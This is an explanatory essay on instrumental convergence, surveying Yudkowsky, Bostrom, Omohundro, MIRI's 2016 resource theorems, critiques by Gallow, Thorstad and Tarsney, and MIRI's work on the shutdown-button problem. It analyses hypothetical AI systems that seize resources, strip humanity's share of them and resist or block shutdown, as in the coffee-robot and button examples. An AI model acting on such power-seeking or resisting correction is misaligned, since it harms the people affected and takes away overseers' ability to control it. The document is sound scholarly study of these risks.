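# MIRI and Eliezer Yudkowsky on why capable AI would seek power by default

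## What Yudkowsky means by instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is the claim that certain strategies, such as acquiring resources, are the best way to pursue most terminal goals, which are the things an agent wants for their own sake. These strategies are called instrumental because an agent chooses them to help achieve some other goal. The claim matters to people who worry about advanced AI mainly because of power-seeking, which means acquiring resources, control or freedom from interference as a means to other goals. If the claim is true, an AI with a harmless-sounding goal could still have reason to take things that people need.

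Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI theorist, is among the best-known advocates of instrumental convergence. In 2000 he co-founded the nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is based in Berkeley, California, and spent many years on the mathematics of making very capable AI safe. Yudkowsky's most careful statement of the idea is a set of entries from about 2016 for Arbital, an online reference work he helped start.

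### Omohundro, Bostrom and the orthogonality thesis

The idea predates the entries. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and their goals from interference, and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives, meaning that they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) kept the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* but disliked the word "drive". He pointed out that we would not normally say people have a "drive" to fill out their tax returns, even though filing taxes averts trouble that would get in the way of many other things they want.

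Bostrom's version, the instrumental convergence thesis, holds that certain things would raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He sorts these things into broad classes: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources.

He paired this with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent of any level of intelligence could have almost any terminal goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and nothing about that skill settles what an agent will use it for. The stock illustration is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and nothing else. (The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, credits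 it to a 2003 paper of Bostrom's.)

In Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky argues for the thesis by imagining aliens who offer a million dollars' worth of wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of paperclips, and they would still remember to eat. Which plan yields how many paperclips is a factual question, so a mind that simply wanted paperclips could work it out without being paid. The weak form of the thesis is that some such agent exists among all possible designs. The strong form adds that the agent need not be twisted, inefficient or confused. Yudkowsky makes no claim here about what anyone will build, and the possible designs also include kind AIs. He uses the thesis to argue both that a nice AI is possible and that a botched attempt at one will not become nice on its own.

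Orthogonality alone makes an unknown AI look unpredictable, since its goal could be anything. Bostrom lists some ways to predict its behavior anyway. One can trust that the designers installed the goal they intended, know that the AI is a copy of a human mind, or reason about means that would serve almost any goal. Reasoning about means works best for the most capable agents, because they are the most likely to notice what would help them. Orthogonality undercuts the hope that intelligence brings benevolence, and convergence is a reason to doubt that an AI with a pointless goal, such as calculating digits of pi, would at least keep to itself. Convergence also supports orthogonality. Yudkowsky argues on Arbital that a paperclip maximizer without curiosity would still do science, because the knowledge would help it make more paperclips later. This answers the objection that it would fall behind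 AIs that love learning for its own sake.

### The definition, and four goals to try it on

The main entry, Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, opens with a traveler who lands on a distant planet and finds a huge structure of metal pipes, crossed by superconducting cables that carry high-voltage current. Even without knowing whether the aliens wanted to make cars, computers, or something else, the traveler would conclude that somebody built it, because moving material and energy efficiently is useful for a very wide range of purposes.

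Yudkowsky's definition starts with a range of possible goals, Y₁, Y₂, Y₃ and so on. Each goal has a policy (a whole course of action) that would best achieve it, and these policies, π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on, will differ in detail. A simple description, such as "transports matter and energy efficiently", divides all possible policies into a class X and everything outside X. If the best policies for most of the goals fall inside X, then X is a convergent instrumental strategy. The end states may have almost nothing in common (a diamond may contain no iron) while the early stages of reaching them look much alike.

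A weak chess player cannot foresee the moves of a much stronger program but can foresee that it will win. Yudkowsky thinks one can similarly predict the kinds of things a superintelligence (an AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every mental task) will do, but not its specific actions. For example, one can guess that it will gather more resources without knowing how.

Yudkowsky's worked example is resource acquisition, which he borrows from Omohundro and tries on four very different goals. A paperclip maximizer needs matter and energy to make paperclips, and a diamond maximizer needs them to make diamonds. An AI that wants only to keep a single button pressed for as long as possible also has a use for more resources, even though pressing a button takes almost none, because its job is never done. It could build fortresses around the button, store energy to maintain them, and burn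 through another star to raise the probability of success from 0.999 to 0.9999. A benevolent AI that wants a flourishing civilization spread across galaxies would also want more resources, without any malice, because it could use them to make that civilization a little larger, happier and longer-lived.

A general condition underlies the four cases. It applies to an agent with a utility function, a rule that assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. The agent will use every joule it can get if, for any plan it might adopt, some other plan uses one more joule and has a slightly higher expected utility. In Bostrom's example, even an AI whose goal is to make just 32 paperclips could make them and then keep acquiring resources to recheck its count, as long as each check made it slightly more confident and nothing else it valued competed for the effort.

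On Arbital, Yudkowsky gives a semiformal account of how many goals count as "most." He takes every program between 20 and 1,000 bits long in a simple programming language and treats each as a utility function that reads a description of an outcome and returns a number. He excludes programs that would take unrealistically long to run and those for which no realistic amount of computing could find good plans. A set of policies X is then convergent if "in an intuitive sense it sure looks like" at least 90% of the remaining functions have their best findable policies inside X. He calls the 90% threshold arbitrary.

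This has the look of a count, and it is nothing of the kind. There are more than 10³⁰⁰ strings of up to 1,000 bits, and for every one that survived the filter somebody would have to know the best plan a superintelligence could find. The 90% expresses how confident one ought to feel. It rests on judgment about a handful of imagined goals, extended to all the others. (MIRI's attempt at actual proofs, in 2016, concerns a far simpler world.)

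### Power without a drive for power

Omohundro's word "drive" can suggest that an agent wants resources or power for their own sake, a reading Yudkowsky is careful to rule out. Everyone on an airplane has bought a ticket, but that doesn't mean they enjoy buying tickets or would probably buy another if offered one. They bought tickets because they wanted to get somewhere. The passengers are consequentialist agents, meaning that they choose actions by the outcomes they expect. In symbols, such an agent picks the policy π with the highest expected utility, E(U | π), and that policy falls in a class X, such as policies that involve buying a ticket, even though X is not a term in U. A paperclip maximizer that also valued resources for their own sake might even end up with fewer paperclips, because it would be tempted to hoard its metal.

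So the strategy lasts only as long as the reason for it. A chess program usually protects its pawns, and gives one up as soon as the sacrifice improves its chance of checkmate. A paperclip maximizer would not ordinarily tear down a working paperclip factory for scrap. (Humans are a messier case. Evolution gave people curiosity as a want in its own right, on top of whatever use the knowledge has, and Yudkowsky allows that some ways of developing AI might do the same.)

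He is just as strict about what qualifies as a convergent strategy. If you want to be in San Francisco, paying him $20,000 for a plane ticket is better than staying at home, but you could pay someone else $400. Showing that a class of strategies is better than doing nothing therefore establishes very little. To qualify, the class must contain, for most goals, a strategy better than any outside it. A broad class such as "acquire resources", which has no obvious rival, meets this standard more easily than a narrow one such as "acquire resources by mining them with pickaxes", which has several.

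Yudkowsky uses the same rule to argue against the suggestion that a superintelligence would find it worthwhile to trade with humans and respect their property. He grants on Arbital that trade might yield more paperclips than doing nothing. But he compares it with a superintelligence that starts out unopposed, spreads as far as it can and converts all the matter it reaches, including human bodies. He supposes this would yield 10⁵⁵ paperclips. He rejects "obey property rights" as a convergent strategy unless somebody can describe a law-abiding plan that yields as many.

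The argument depends heavily on the AI being unopposed. Bostrom notes that expansion may not be worthwhile for agents that lack easy ways to acquire resources or that compete with others of similar power. For an AI that humans or other AIs could still stop, trade might well be the better option.

### The limits Yudkowsky sets

The claim is about a default, so it allows exceptions. If you value a particular oak tree, you won't cut it down for wood, even though doing so would serve most of the utility functions you might have had. The main exception for AI is an agent with both a bounded goal, which it can satisfy within a limited region and time and with limited effort, and a penalty in its utility function for large effects on the world. Such an agent might take only the minimum it needed. It needs both features because a modest goal alone may not be enough, as the 32-paperclip AI illustrates.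 Engineers would have to work to build in these features, and if that work failed, Yudkowsky expects the agent to fall back to the default.

The agent must also understand its own situation. In Arbital's *Big-picture strategic awareness*, Yudkowsky says an AI reaches this threshold when it knows that it is an AI, that it runs on a computer, that programmers surround it, and that the wider world is relevant to its goals. Past that point he expects trouble with corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let its operators correct it, change its goals or shut it down. He thought the machine-learning programs of 2016 fell well short of the threshold. But he allowed that a system might come to seek computing power without reasoning about itself. If it did better each time its programmers gave it more computing power, training could reinforce whatever behavior accompanied the increase.

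The limit that matters most for arguments about real laboratories is that claims about instrumental convergence "are not futurological predictions", as Yudkowsky writes on Arbital. They describe "a logical property of the larger design space of possible agents". He takes no position there on whether AI developers will want to build agents that avoid a convergent strategy, will try to, or will succeed. Somebody could accept instrumental convergence and still have no idea how likely a given company's training run is to produce a dangerous agent. Alex Turner, who wrote his doctoral thesis on where instrumental convergence comes from, similarly argues in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* (2026) that nobody can predict bad outcomes without some view of how AIs will tend to select their plans.

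### Gallow's test of "most goals"

Bostrom's wording moves from "would help" to "will probably pursue", a step that philosophers have criticized. J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, observes that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but that he is not at all likely to try to become one, given the time it would take and the odds of failure. David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, says that he has many uses for money but would not rob a bank, because he also values fairness and the welfare of others. He adds that an argument for catastrophe must show that agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree, not just to some degree.

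The billionaire example doesn't refute Yudkowsky's definition, because the best policy is chosen after counting its costs. The bank example is harder to answer. An agent that cares about other people has a utility function whose best policy involves less grabbing, so the argument depends on what share of possible goals are like that.

Gallow imagines a perfectly rational superintelligent agent, Sia, and represents its desires as a function that assigns a number to every possible world (a complete way for things to turn out). He draws the function at random so that every world has the same expected value, each world's value is as likely to fall a given distance above that expectation as below it, and the values of different worlds are independent. It follows that, for any two options in a one-off decision, such as world conquest and gardening, random desires are exactly as likely to favor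 the first over the second as the reverse.

With three or more options, Sia can be more likely to choose some than others, and Gallow finds that she leans toward options that leave less to chance. The value of an option that leads to one world for certain varies as much as that world's random value, while an option that could lead to many worlds has an average of their values, which is seldom extreme enough to be the highest. (For normally distributed desires, the spread of an option's value is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities.) The effect can be mild. In Gallow's illustration, the three options have chances of about 38%, 33% and 29% of being chosen.

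When decisions come in sequence, Sia also leans toward keeping its desires. Suppose it will later choose between prizes *a* and *b*, and changing its desires now would guarantee that it picks *a*. Keeping its desires lets it choose the better of two worlds, while changing them leads to a single world. If the values of all three worlds come from the same distribution, keeping its desires is the better choice two times in three. For the same reason, Sia favors options that leave more choices for later. If it can either take one specific prize now or wait and pick from nine others, it waits nine times in ten. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* rejects even the lean toward keeping desires, arguing that dropping a goal does not mean neglecting the means to any goal the agent still has.

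The biases Gallow finds are far from a drive for power, and they include no general bias toward survival, cognitive enhancement, technology or resources. The bias toward keeping choices open can even favor playing Russian roulette, if each round Sia survives brings another choice and the safe option ends the game. A bias toward an option also means only that Sia is more likely to choose it than if all the options were equally likely. Someone picking a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to say either. In Gallow's view the biases "at best weakly support" Bostrom's conclusion that machine superintelligence is likely to lead to catastrophe.

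The even-odds result in Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* weakens Yudkowsky's claim less than it seems to. When Gallow put a draft online, one commenter pointed out that the result compares single plans, while convergence is about classes of plans. Any two plans a million steps long may be equally likely to beat each other, yet almost every winning plan may begin with "improve technology" if that step makes all the later ones more effective. This is what Yudkowsky's X describes. Gallow had already said in the same exchange that plans which open up more choices gain from being more numerous but lose from being less predictable, and that he had no idea which effect would be larger.

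Tarsney responds to both Gallow and Thorstad. He also samples utility functions at random, and he does find that power is a convergent goal under several definitions of power. But one often cannot tell which of two options offers more power without knowing something about the agent's goals, so the finding may predict little. He thinks it predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, and Yudkowsky's unopposed paperclip maximizer is such an agent.

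Another commenter on Gallow's draft objected to the condition that the values an agent assigns to different worlds are unrelated. An agent that likes paperclips will rate two worlds that differ by a single paperclip about the same, but in Gallow's sample the two ratings have nothing to do with each other. A table of unrelated numbers for every possible world will not fit into a program of 1,000 bits, so Yudkowsky's recipe leaves out nearly every desire in Gallow's sample. Gallow's theorems therefore leave the 90% figure unproved. Gallow said in his defense that he had picked the most natural distribution he could think of and would like to hear of a better one.

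The same commenter suggested the distribution of goals that real training methods produce, as the only one that isn't arbitrary. At the start of his paper, Gallow had set aside a related worry, that an AI trained for a particular task is more likely to end up wanting to do that task than wanting something drawn at random from all possible desires.

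## The 2016 theorems and what they prove

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016), MIRI's own attempt at proofs, starts from a much more definite agent than Gallow's, one that wants particular things in particular places. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen was then a doctoral student at Berkeley and a MIRI associate, and Nate Soares was MIRI's executive director. They write that the theorems "are not mathematically difficult" and will look trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro's argument obvious. But plenty of people did not find it obvious. Some expected a superintelligence to trade with humans, and others expected it to ignore them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares wanted to pin down the conditions under which either would happen.

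### Regions, resources and lunches

The universe in their model consists of a finite number of separate regions, each in some state. At every time step the agent picks an action for each region, and that action and the region's current state determine the region's next state. The agent also has a pool of resources to divide among the regions. The resources it allocates to a region limit which actions it can take there, and an action may use resources up, return them or produce more. A machine or a technique counts as a resource if having it makes new actions possible. Regions affect one another only through the shared pool.

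The agent has a utility function for each region and adds up the results: U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ). Only the final state has value in itself. A strategy is a complete sequence of actions and allocations, and it is feasible if the agent has the resources it requires at every step. The agent takes the best feasible strategy without having to search for it.

Four definitions do most of the work:

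- The agent is *indifferent* to a region if every state of that region gives it the same utility.
- A *null action* is one that yields no new resources.
- A *cheap lunch* is a strategy within one region that always gives back at least the resources the agent puts in, and at some point yields extra. It is meant to cover things that pay for themselves, such as solar panels.
- A *free lunch* is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to start with.

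Theorem 1 concerns an agent that is indifferent to some region. If the region contains a cheap lunch that needs only resources left unused by one of the agent's best strategies, then at least one best strategy includes a non-null action there. The result is weak, since another equally good strategy might take no action in the region.

Let u be the most utility the agent can get from the rest of the universe without taking anything from the region. By Theorem 2, if the cheap lunch would provide enough resources for a strategy elsewhere that is worth more than u, then every best strategy includes a non-null action in the region. This is because a strategy that takes nothing from the region gets at most u elsewhere, and the agent has a better one available.

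Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that does care about the region. Let Δ be the difference between the utilities the agent assigns to the region's best and worst states. The agent still takes resources from the region if doing so lets it get more than u + Δ elsewhere, because the gain elsewhere then exceeds the most it could lose in the region.

But a "non-null action" can be very small. A superintelligence that put up one useful solar panel in the Sahara and touched nothing else would satisfy all three theorems. Benson-Tilsen and Soares rely on an example to support the claim that an agent would strip a region bare.

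### A universe of eight bits

In the example, called the Bit Universe, each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X. At every step, the agent may burn one 0 or 1 in each region, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. The agent may also flip one bit in each region, from 0 to 1 or back, which uses one unit of energy. The agent's utility is the number of 1s at the end, with each 1 multiplied by its region's weight.

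Take just two regions. Region *a* has four 0s and a weight of 1. Region *h*, where the humans live, has four 1s and a weight of *w*. If the agent leaves *h* alone, it has to get its energy from *a*, so it burns two of the 0s there and flips the other two. That yields 2 + 4*w*. If it burns everything in *h* instead, it can flip all four bits in *a*, which yields 4. It could also burn only part of *h*:

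| Bits burned in *h* | 1s in *a* at the end | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 + 4*w* |
| 1 | 2 | 2 + 3*w* |
| 2 | 3 | 3 + 2*w* |
| 3 | 3 | 3 + *w* |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |

The last row is best when *w* is below 1/2, so the agent strips *h* completely, but above 1/2 the first row is best and the agent leaves *h* alone. Theorem 3 gives the same threshold because *h*'s energy raises what the agent gets from *a* by 2, and the state of *h* can matter to the agent by at most 4*w*.

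If *a* is much bigger, with a hundred 0s, the agent ends up with 50 1s there without *h*'s energy and 52 with it. The gain is still 2 and the threshold is still 1/2. Abundance elsewhere neither protects *h* from an agent that is indifferent to it nor increases the agent's incentive to burn it, because four more units of energy are as useful as before. The incentive would disappear if the agent ran out of things to do. If *a* had started with nothing but 1s, an indifferent agent would have no use for the energy and might or might not burn *h*, which is the case Theorem 1 covers.

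So far, the humans have been lucky, because the agent prefers 1s and their region is already full of them. Suppose instead that *h* starts with four 0s, like the original *a*, and that the people there want to keep them. There are now eight 0s, and every flip requires a burn, so the agent can end up with at most four 1s. It burns *h* to fill *a* with 1s if *w* is below 1, and burns *a* to fill *h* with 1s if *w* is above 1. Either way, none of the 0s that people wanted are left. More generally, Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that for any positive weight, at most one 0 remains in *h*. An agent that cares about the humans' region still changes it to suit its own preferences, and they think human preferences are too complicated for the agent's to match them by luck.

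### Trade, sunlight and two ways out

On trade, Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that the agent will cooperate with humans as long as cooperation yields more than taking their resources. They grant that it may well yield more for a machine that isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole. This no longer holds once the machine can rearrange the human region in ways that people cannot prevent and that yield far more than trade.

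They are also unconvinced that a superintelligence would leave humans alone because space has more to offer. Anyone who argues this has to show that stripping Earth as well would use more resources than it yields. They find this implausible, since a square meter of land gets about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and holds, on average, roughly another 10⁸ joules in plants and other living matter.

Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, makes the same point without the theorems. Earth catches about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light. Asking a superintelligence that has enclosed the Sun to leave a gap for Earth is like asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, and his wealth is not a reason for him to agree. The law of comparative advantage does not guarantee that humanity could trade for the sunlight. It says that two countries can both gain from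 trade even if one is better at producing everything, but it assumes that both continue to exist. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but that work was not always worth the cost of their hay.

The theorems don't show that every powerful AI is dangerous, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe two ways to avoid the danger. People could avoid building powerful autonomous agents that maximize a utility function or come close to it, or they could build them with a goal that gives them the right incentives toward the places where people live. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reject a powerful maximizer that has large effects on the world and a goal that leaves out part of what humans value. In *New paper*, a short announcement from November 2015, MIRI pointed to its own research on both approaches: teaching an AI human values, and corrigibility, which might keep an AI safe even if its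 goals were wrong.

Avoiding maximizers is harder than it sounds. The economist Herbert Simon had proposed agents that "satisfice", meaning they accept any plan that is good enough. But building a powerful maximizer to do the job is very likely to be good enough.

### What the model leaves out

Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit two big limits. The agent in their model reasons without bounds, which they say more or less assumes that it is omniscient. Real systems depend on shortcuts and approximations, and the model does not predict when such a system would start stripping regions of resources. They expect a sufficiently powerful approximate maximizer to do so if it could figure out how, but this is their judgment and the theorems do not prove it.

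The agent is also outside its universe. No region contains the computer it runs on, so nothing in the model can damage it unless somebody adds a special rule, such as one that removes all the agent's useful actions when certain regions enter certain states. "Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" concludes that powerful AI systems will probably have incentives both to preserve themselves and to amass resources, but its theorems support only the claim about resources. Human resistance is similarly missing, because it is part of how *h* responds to an action, and the agent already knows how *h* responds.

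A reader of *Walkthrough of ‘Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals’*, an informal guide to the proofs, objected to its description of them as a proof of instrumental convergence. The reader's point was that instrumental convergence "is not a mathematical fact", so all anyone can do is build toy models in which it happens, then ask how much the result depends on the details and how much the toy resembles the world. (The same reader expected it to turn up in a wide class of toy models, and to matter in reality.)

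### Who sets the weights?

The Bit Universe agent gets its *w* from outside, most likely from its designers. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, thinks they would naturally make *w* large and that this would be "a simple matter". The agent would then look for chances to move resources into the human region from places it cares about less, which doesn't seem catastrophic.

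He sees little to learn from a model that assumes an agent cares nothing for humans. It is no surprise that humans fare badly in such a model, just as he cares little for coffee beans and grinds them up every morning. But the argument from power-seeking is supposed to apply to a wide variety of agents, including some that do care about people.

Theorem 3 does apply to agents like that, but Thorstad objects that it only describes tradeoffs. Most people sometimes move resources from one place to another, and often they should. Predicting a catastrophe requires showing that a superintelligence would accept a trade so extreme that it permanently disempowers humanity. Philosophers have spent decades on ways to block extreme trades, such as rules that forbid certain acts whatever the gain, or utility functions with an upper limit. Thorstad asks why an AI smart enough to overpower humanity would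 be too simple to use any of these.

He also suggests some simple repairs. The AI could estimate the probability γ that humans would judge an act not to be catastrophic, then multiply the act's utility by γ, or refuse any act whose γ is too low. In the first eight-bit universe with *w* = 0, stripping *h* yields 4 and leaving it alone yields 2. If γ is 0.1 for stripping and 1 for leaving it alone, multiplication changes the scores to 0.4 and 2, so the agent leaves *h* alone. With the same values of γ, the agent would still strip *h* if that yielded more than ten times as much as leaving it alone. A cutoff avoids this weakness, but it works only if the AI follows the rule and estimates γ honestly.

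These repairs are not really counterexamples to the theorems. An agent that refuses acts below a cutoff isn't the unrestricted maximizer that the theorems describe, and giving *h* a large weight is an attempt to give the AI the right goal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares had listed both kinds of repair. Thorstad disagrees with them about how difficult the repairs are. He thinks there are several simple options that nobody has ruled out, while they wrote in 2016 that it was not at all clear how to make any such repair reliable.

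A large *w* also only partly solves the problem. It saves the humans who live among 1s but not those who want their 0s, because the agent then remakes their region instead of burning it. The designers would have to get right both what the AI wants for *h* and how much it cares. Thorstad can correctly reply that the claim that an AI's preferences would be independent of ours goes well beyond the theorems, since the proofs don't cover how an AI comes to have its goals.

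In his 2026 paper, Thorstad adds that a flawed goal need not be catastrophic. An AI that puts slightly too much value on people drinking green tea is misaligned, in the sense that its designers would not want it to have that goal, but it isn't dangerous. The dangerous cases are an AI that gives far too little weight to human disempowerment, and an AI that could get enough of something else to outweigh it. The second case is roughly Theorem 3's condition in words. Thorstad doubts that designers would make errors this large, because language models understand ordinary morality well. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

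A model's good answer to a hypothetical question is decent evidence about what it understands but much weaker evidence about what it wants, and Theorem 3 depends on what an agent wants. MIRI's reasons to doubt that designers can choose what an AI wants are separate from these theorems.

Even if Thorstad is right about all of it, the theorems show that an agent of this kind won't leave you alone just because it is indifferent to you. If it can get something useful out of the place where you live without using up more resources than it gains, it will, unless it cares about the place enough to hold back. Having plenty of resources elsewhere or being able to trade doesn't change that. Thorstad finds this obvious, but it was worth proving to people who had denied it. The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. Yudkowsky says of Arnault's $77 that almost everything depends on the words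 "if he wanted to", and Thorstad complains that nobody has shown what a superintelligence would want.

The theorems apply to every utility function that meets their conditions, but they don't establish what share of utility functions do. So they don't show how likely a capable AI is to seek power, and they don't support the 90% in Yudkowsky's Arbital definition.

### Power without regions

Later papers did try to say something about "most" goals. One of them, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Turner and colleagues, uses a different model. Tarsney thinks that both kinds of theorem assume too much. Bostrom's thesis covers a wide range of goals and situations, so a proof about regions with particular rules for resources gives it only limited support.

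Tarsney's own framework is a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of several outcomes. At each position in the tree, an agent can bring about a certain set of lotteries, which are assignments of probabilities to the outcomes. Roughly, a more powerful position is one with a larger set. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and may accept some loss or risk to get there. In both cases the agent gains options and gives none up, but Tarsney points out that most real choices open some possibilities and close others.

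When neither set contains the other, the comparison can depend on the agent's goals. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 1/4, leaving each of the rest at 1/12. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome prefers the first option, because the second leaves a 1/12 chance of that outcome. An agent that only wants to bring about one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 1/4 chance instead of 1/9. No single ranking of the two options by power predicts both agents' choices.

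Because of cases like this, Tarsney thinks convergence may not predict much, though he sees "at least an element of truth" in it. He makes an exception for agents that could gain absolute or near-absolute power. An agent with absolute power can bring about any outcome for certain, so an agent that maximizes expected utility can do no better, whatever it wants. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive, unless the agent already expects to do very well without it or would have to give up a great deal to seek it. In a world where many agents hold each other in check, as people do now, seeking power is risky and can mean giving up other things you want, such as a quiet private life, so convergence may not help much in predicting what an AI will do.

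Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have anything like random goals. He writes that, for all he has shown, they could predictably have values that make them disinclined to seek power, or values close enough to ours that their having power would do no harm.

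## Why MIRI expects capable AI to seek power and resist correction

Tarsney leaves open the possibility that real AI systems will have values that make them disinclined to seek power. MIRI's forecast depends on showing that this is unlikely, and instrumental convergence alone can't show it, as Yudkowsky had conceded on Arbital. He supplies the missing premises in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to kill everyone. AGI means AI that can reason about as wide a range of problems as people can. In point −3 he assumes that readers know what orthogonality and instrumental convergence are and why they are true. Most of the rest of the list is about how people build AI and whether they could correct it if it went wrong.

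The forecast is about present methods. In the edition on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky writes that "none of this is about anything being impossible in principle". He guesses that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months. Without the textbook, they have to get it right on the first try that matters, because an AI that kills everyone leaves nobody to learn from the mistake. He sets a low standard for success and would accept a powerful AI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

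### What training leaves open

Developers train a modern AI by adjusting the numbers inside it until it scores well on some objective. Yudkowsky argues in point 16 that this doesn't make the objective the AI's own goal, even if the objective is exact and the training is intense. His evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favored inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of your genes you pass on, directly or through relatives. People ended up wanting other things, and once they knew enough, they invented contraception. He adds in point 17 that nobody has a general way to put a particular goal inside an AI, or to check that the goal is there and not just how the AI behaves.

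Evolution is a single case. It shows that optimizing for one goal can produce a mind with other goals, but it doesn't show how far those goals will be from the original one. Thorstad mentions a smaller example from AI, in which an agent learned to open chests with keys and came to value the keys themselves. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. He expects such errors to become rarer as systems grow more capable and train on more varied situations. He also says that no known example comes close to the kind of error that would lead an AI to disempower humanity.

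Yudkowsky's point 21 is a reason to doubt that greater capability will help. Training corrects an AI's false beliefs because they lead to failed predictions, but it doesn't correct a wrong goal that leads to the right behavior in every training case. For example, an AI that wants its operators to be well and an AI that wants them to say they are well will get the same score as long as the operators are honest throughout training, so training doesn't push the second AI toward the first one's goal.

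Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar formalized a related idea in 2023. They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function (a rule that scores each state of the world) that would have made it behave perfectly in training. The agent then faces a new situation, where it can either shut down or go on to other states it has never seen. For any reward function that favors shutting down, there is another that swaps the reward for being shut down with the reward for a state the agent could keep returning to. The agent is equally likely to learn either function, because neither state came up in training. But an agent with the swapped function stays on, provided it cares enough about the future. The agent therefore has at most an even chance of shutting down, and that chance falls as the number of states to swap with grows.

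Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, rejects the assumption that all these functions are equally likely. You wouldn't steal an unattended albino snake, even though the situation is new to you and you could do many bad things with a snake, because you already know what theft is. He argues that language models also learn general features of situations and apply them to new ones. This is a good objection to the theorem, and it weakens point 21 too. Training finds some goals much more easily than others, and point 21 gives no reason why the intended goal shouldn't be one of the easy ones.

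Point 22 is meant to give that reason. Yudkowsky thinks general intelligence has a fairly simple core, which is why human brains could get people to the Moon although evolution never selected for space travel. He expects enough training to find this core, which will then work on problems that never came up in training. He sees no equally simple core for alignment (having the goals the designers intended). So when an AI becomes much more capable, he expects its skills to carry over to new situations better than its good behavior does. His evidence is again evolution, which failed to make people want genetic fitness even though that is a simple goal. But early humans had no concept of genetic fitness that evolution could have turned into a goal, whereas language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people want.

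### The coffee and the sum

If developers can't give an AI the right goal, they might still be able to build one that lets them correct it. In point 24 Yudkowsky separates two projects that he thinks people confuse. The first is to build an AI that wants exactly what humanity would want on reflection, and then let it run with no way to stop it. He thinks this goal is far too complicated to get right on the first try. The second is to build a corrigible AI, which doesn't want exactly what we want but still accepts correction. He considers this somewhat less hopeless, but still "lethally unworkable".

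Nearly every goal gives an AI a reason to stay on. As Yudkowsky puts it in point 23 of "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead". A robot sent to fetch coffee only has to notice that being switched off would stop the coffee from arriving. This gives it a reason to stay on even if it doesn't fear death or value its own existence, and the same is true of almost any other task.

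Yudkowsky compares making such an AI corrigible to training a system on many sums until it has learned how to add, then trying to teach it that 222 + 222 = 555. The system might give that answer on its training examples. But the answer conflicts with everything else it knows about addition, so he expects the exception to fail on problems very different from those examples. In this analogy, addition stands for planning ahead, and the 555 stands for letting people switch the AI off.

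The analogy fits an AI that wants coffee and has a separate rule about the off switch. It fits less well if the AI wants to be correctable, because wanting that is not an error in the way that 555 is a wrong answer, and by the orthogonality thesis a very intelligent agent could want it. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes building AI whose overriding goal is to empower particular humans to guide, correct and control it. Max Harms works at MIRI and shares much of its pessimism, but he thinks an AI's reasons to resist correction come from goals other than corrigibility. In an interview with Robert Wiblin in October 2025, he noted that essentially nobody had tested the idea in practice. Jeremy Gillen, formerly of MIRI, argues against Harms in *AI Corrigibility Debate* and doubts that the approach would make a superintelligence behave better on an early try.

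### MIRI's attempt at a shutdown button

Yudkowsky also supports point 23 with MIRI's experience. By his account, its researchers looked for a consistent formula for an agent that would accept a shutdown but wouldn't try to bring one about, and they didn't find one. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, including Yudkowsky, made this attempt in *Corrigibility* (2015). They wanted a utility function that makes an agent shut down when someone presses a button and gives it no reason to prevent or cause a press. Any machines or programs the agent creates should also obey the button, and the agent should otherwise do its normal job. They chose this problem as a small model of correction in general and did not plan to put literal buttons on AIs.

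In the model, the agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The simplest formula gives the agent its normal utility if nobody presses the button and a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose the normal job is worth 10, the chance of a press is even, and the agent can give up 1 unit of work to prevent one. If shutting down is worth 2, leaving the button alone yields 6 on average and blocking it yields 9, so the agent blocks it. If shutting down is worth 20, the agent would rather be shut down, and it might do something harmful to make the programmers press the button. At exactly 10 it has no reason to do either, but the reward needed for this balance changes with the agent's prospects. For example, an agent that wins the lottery has more to gain by staying on.

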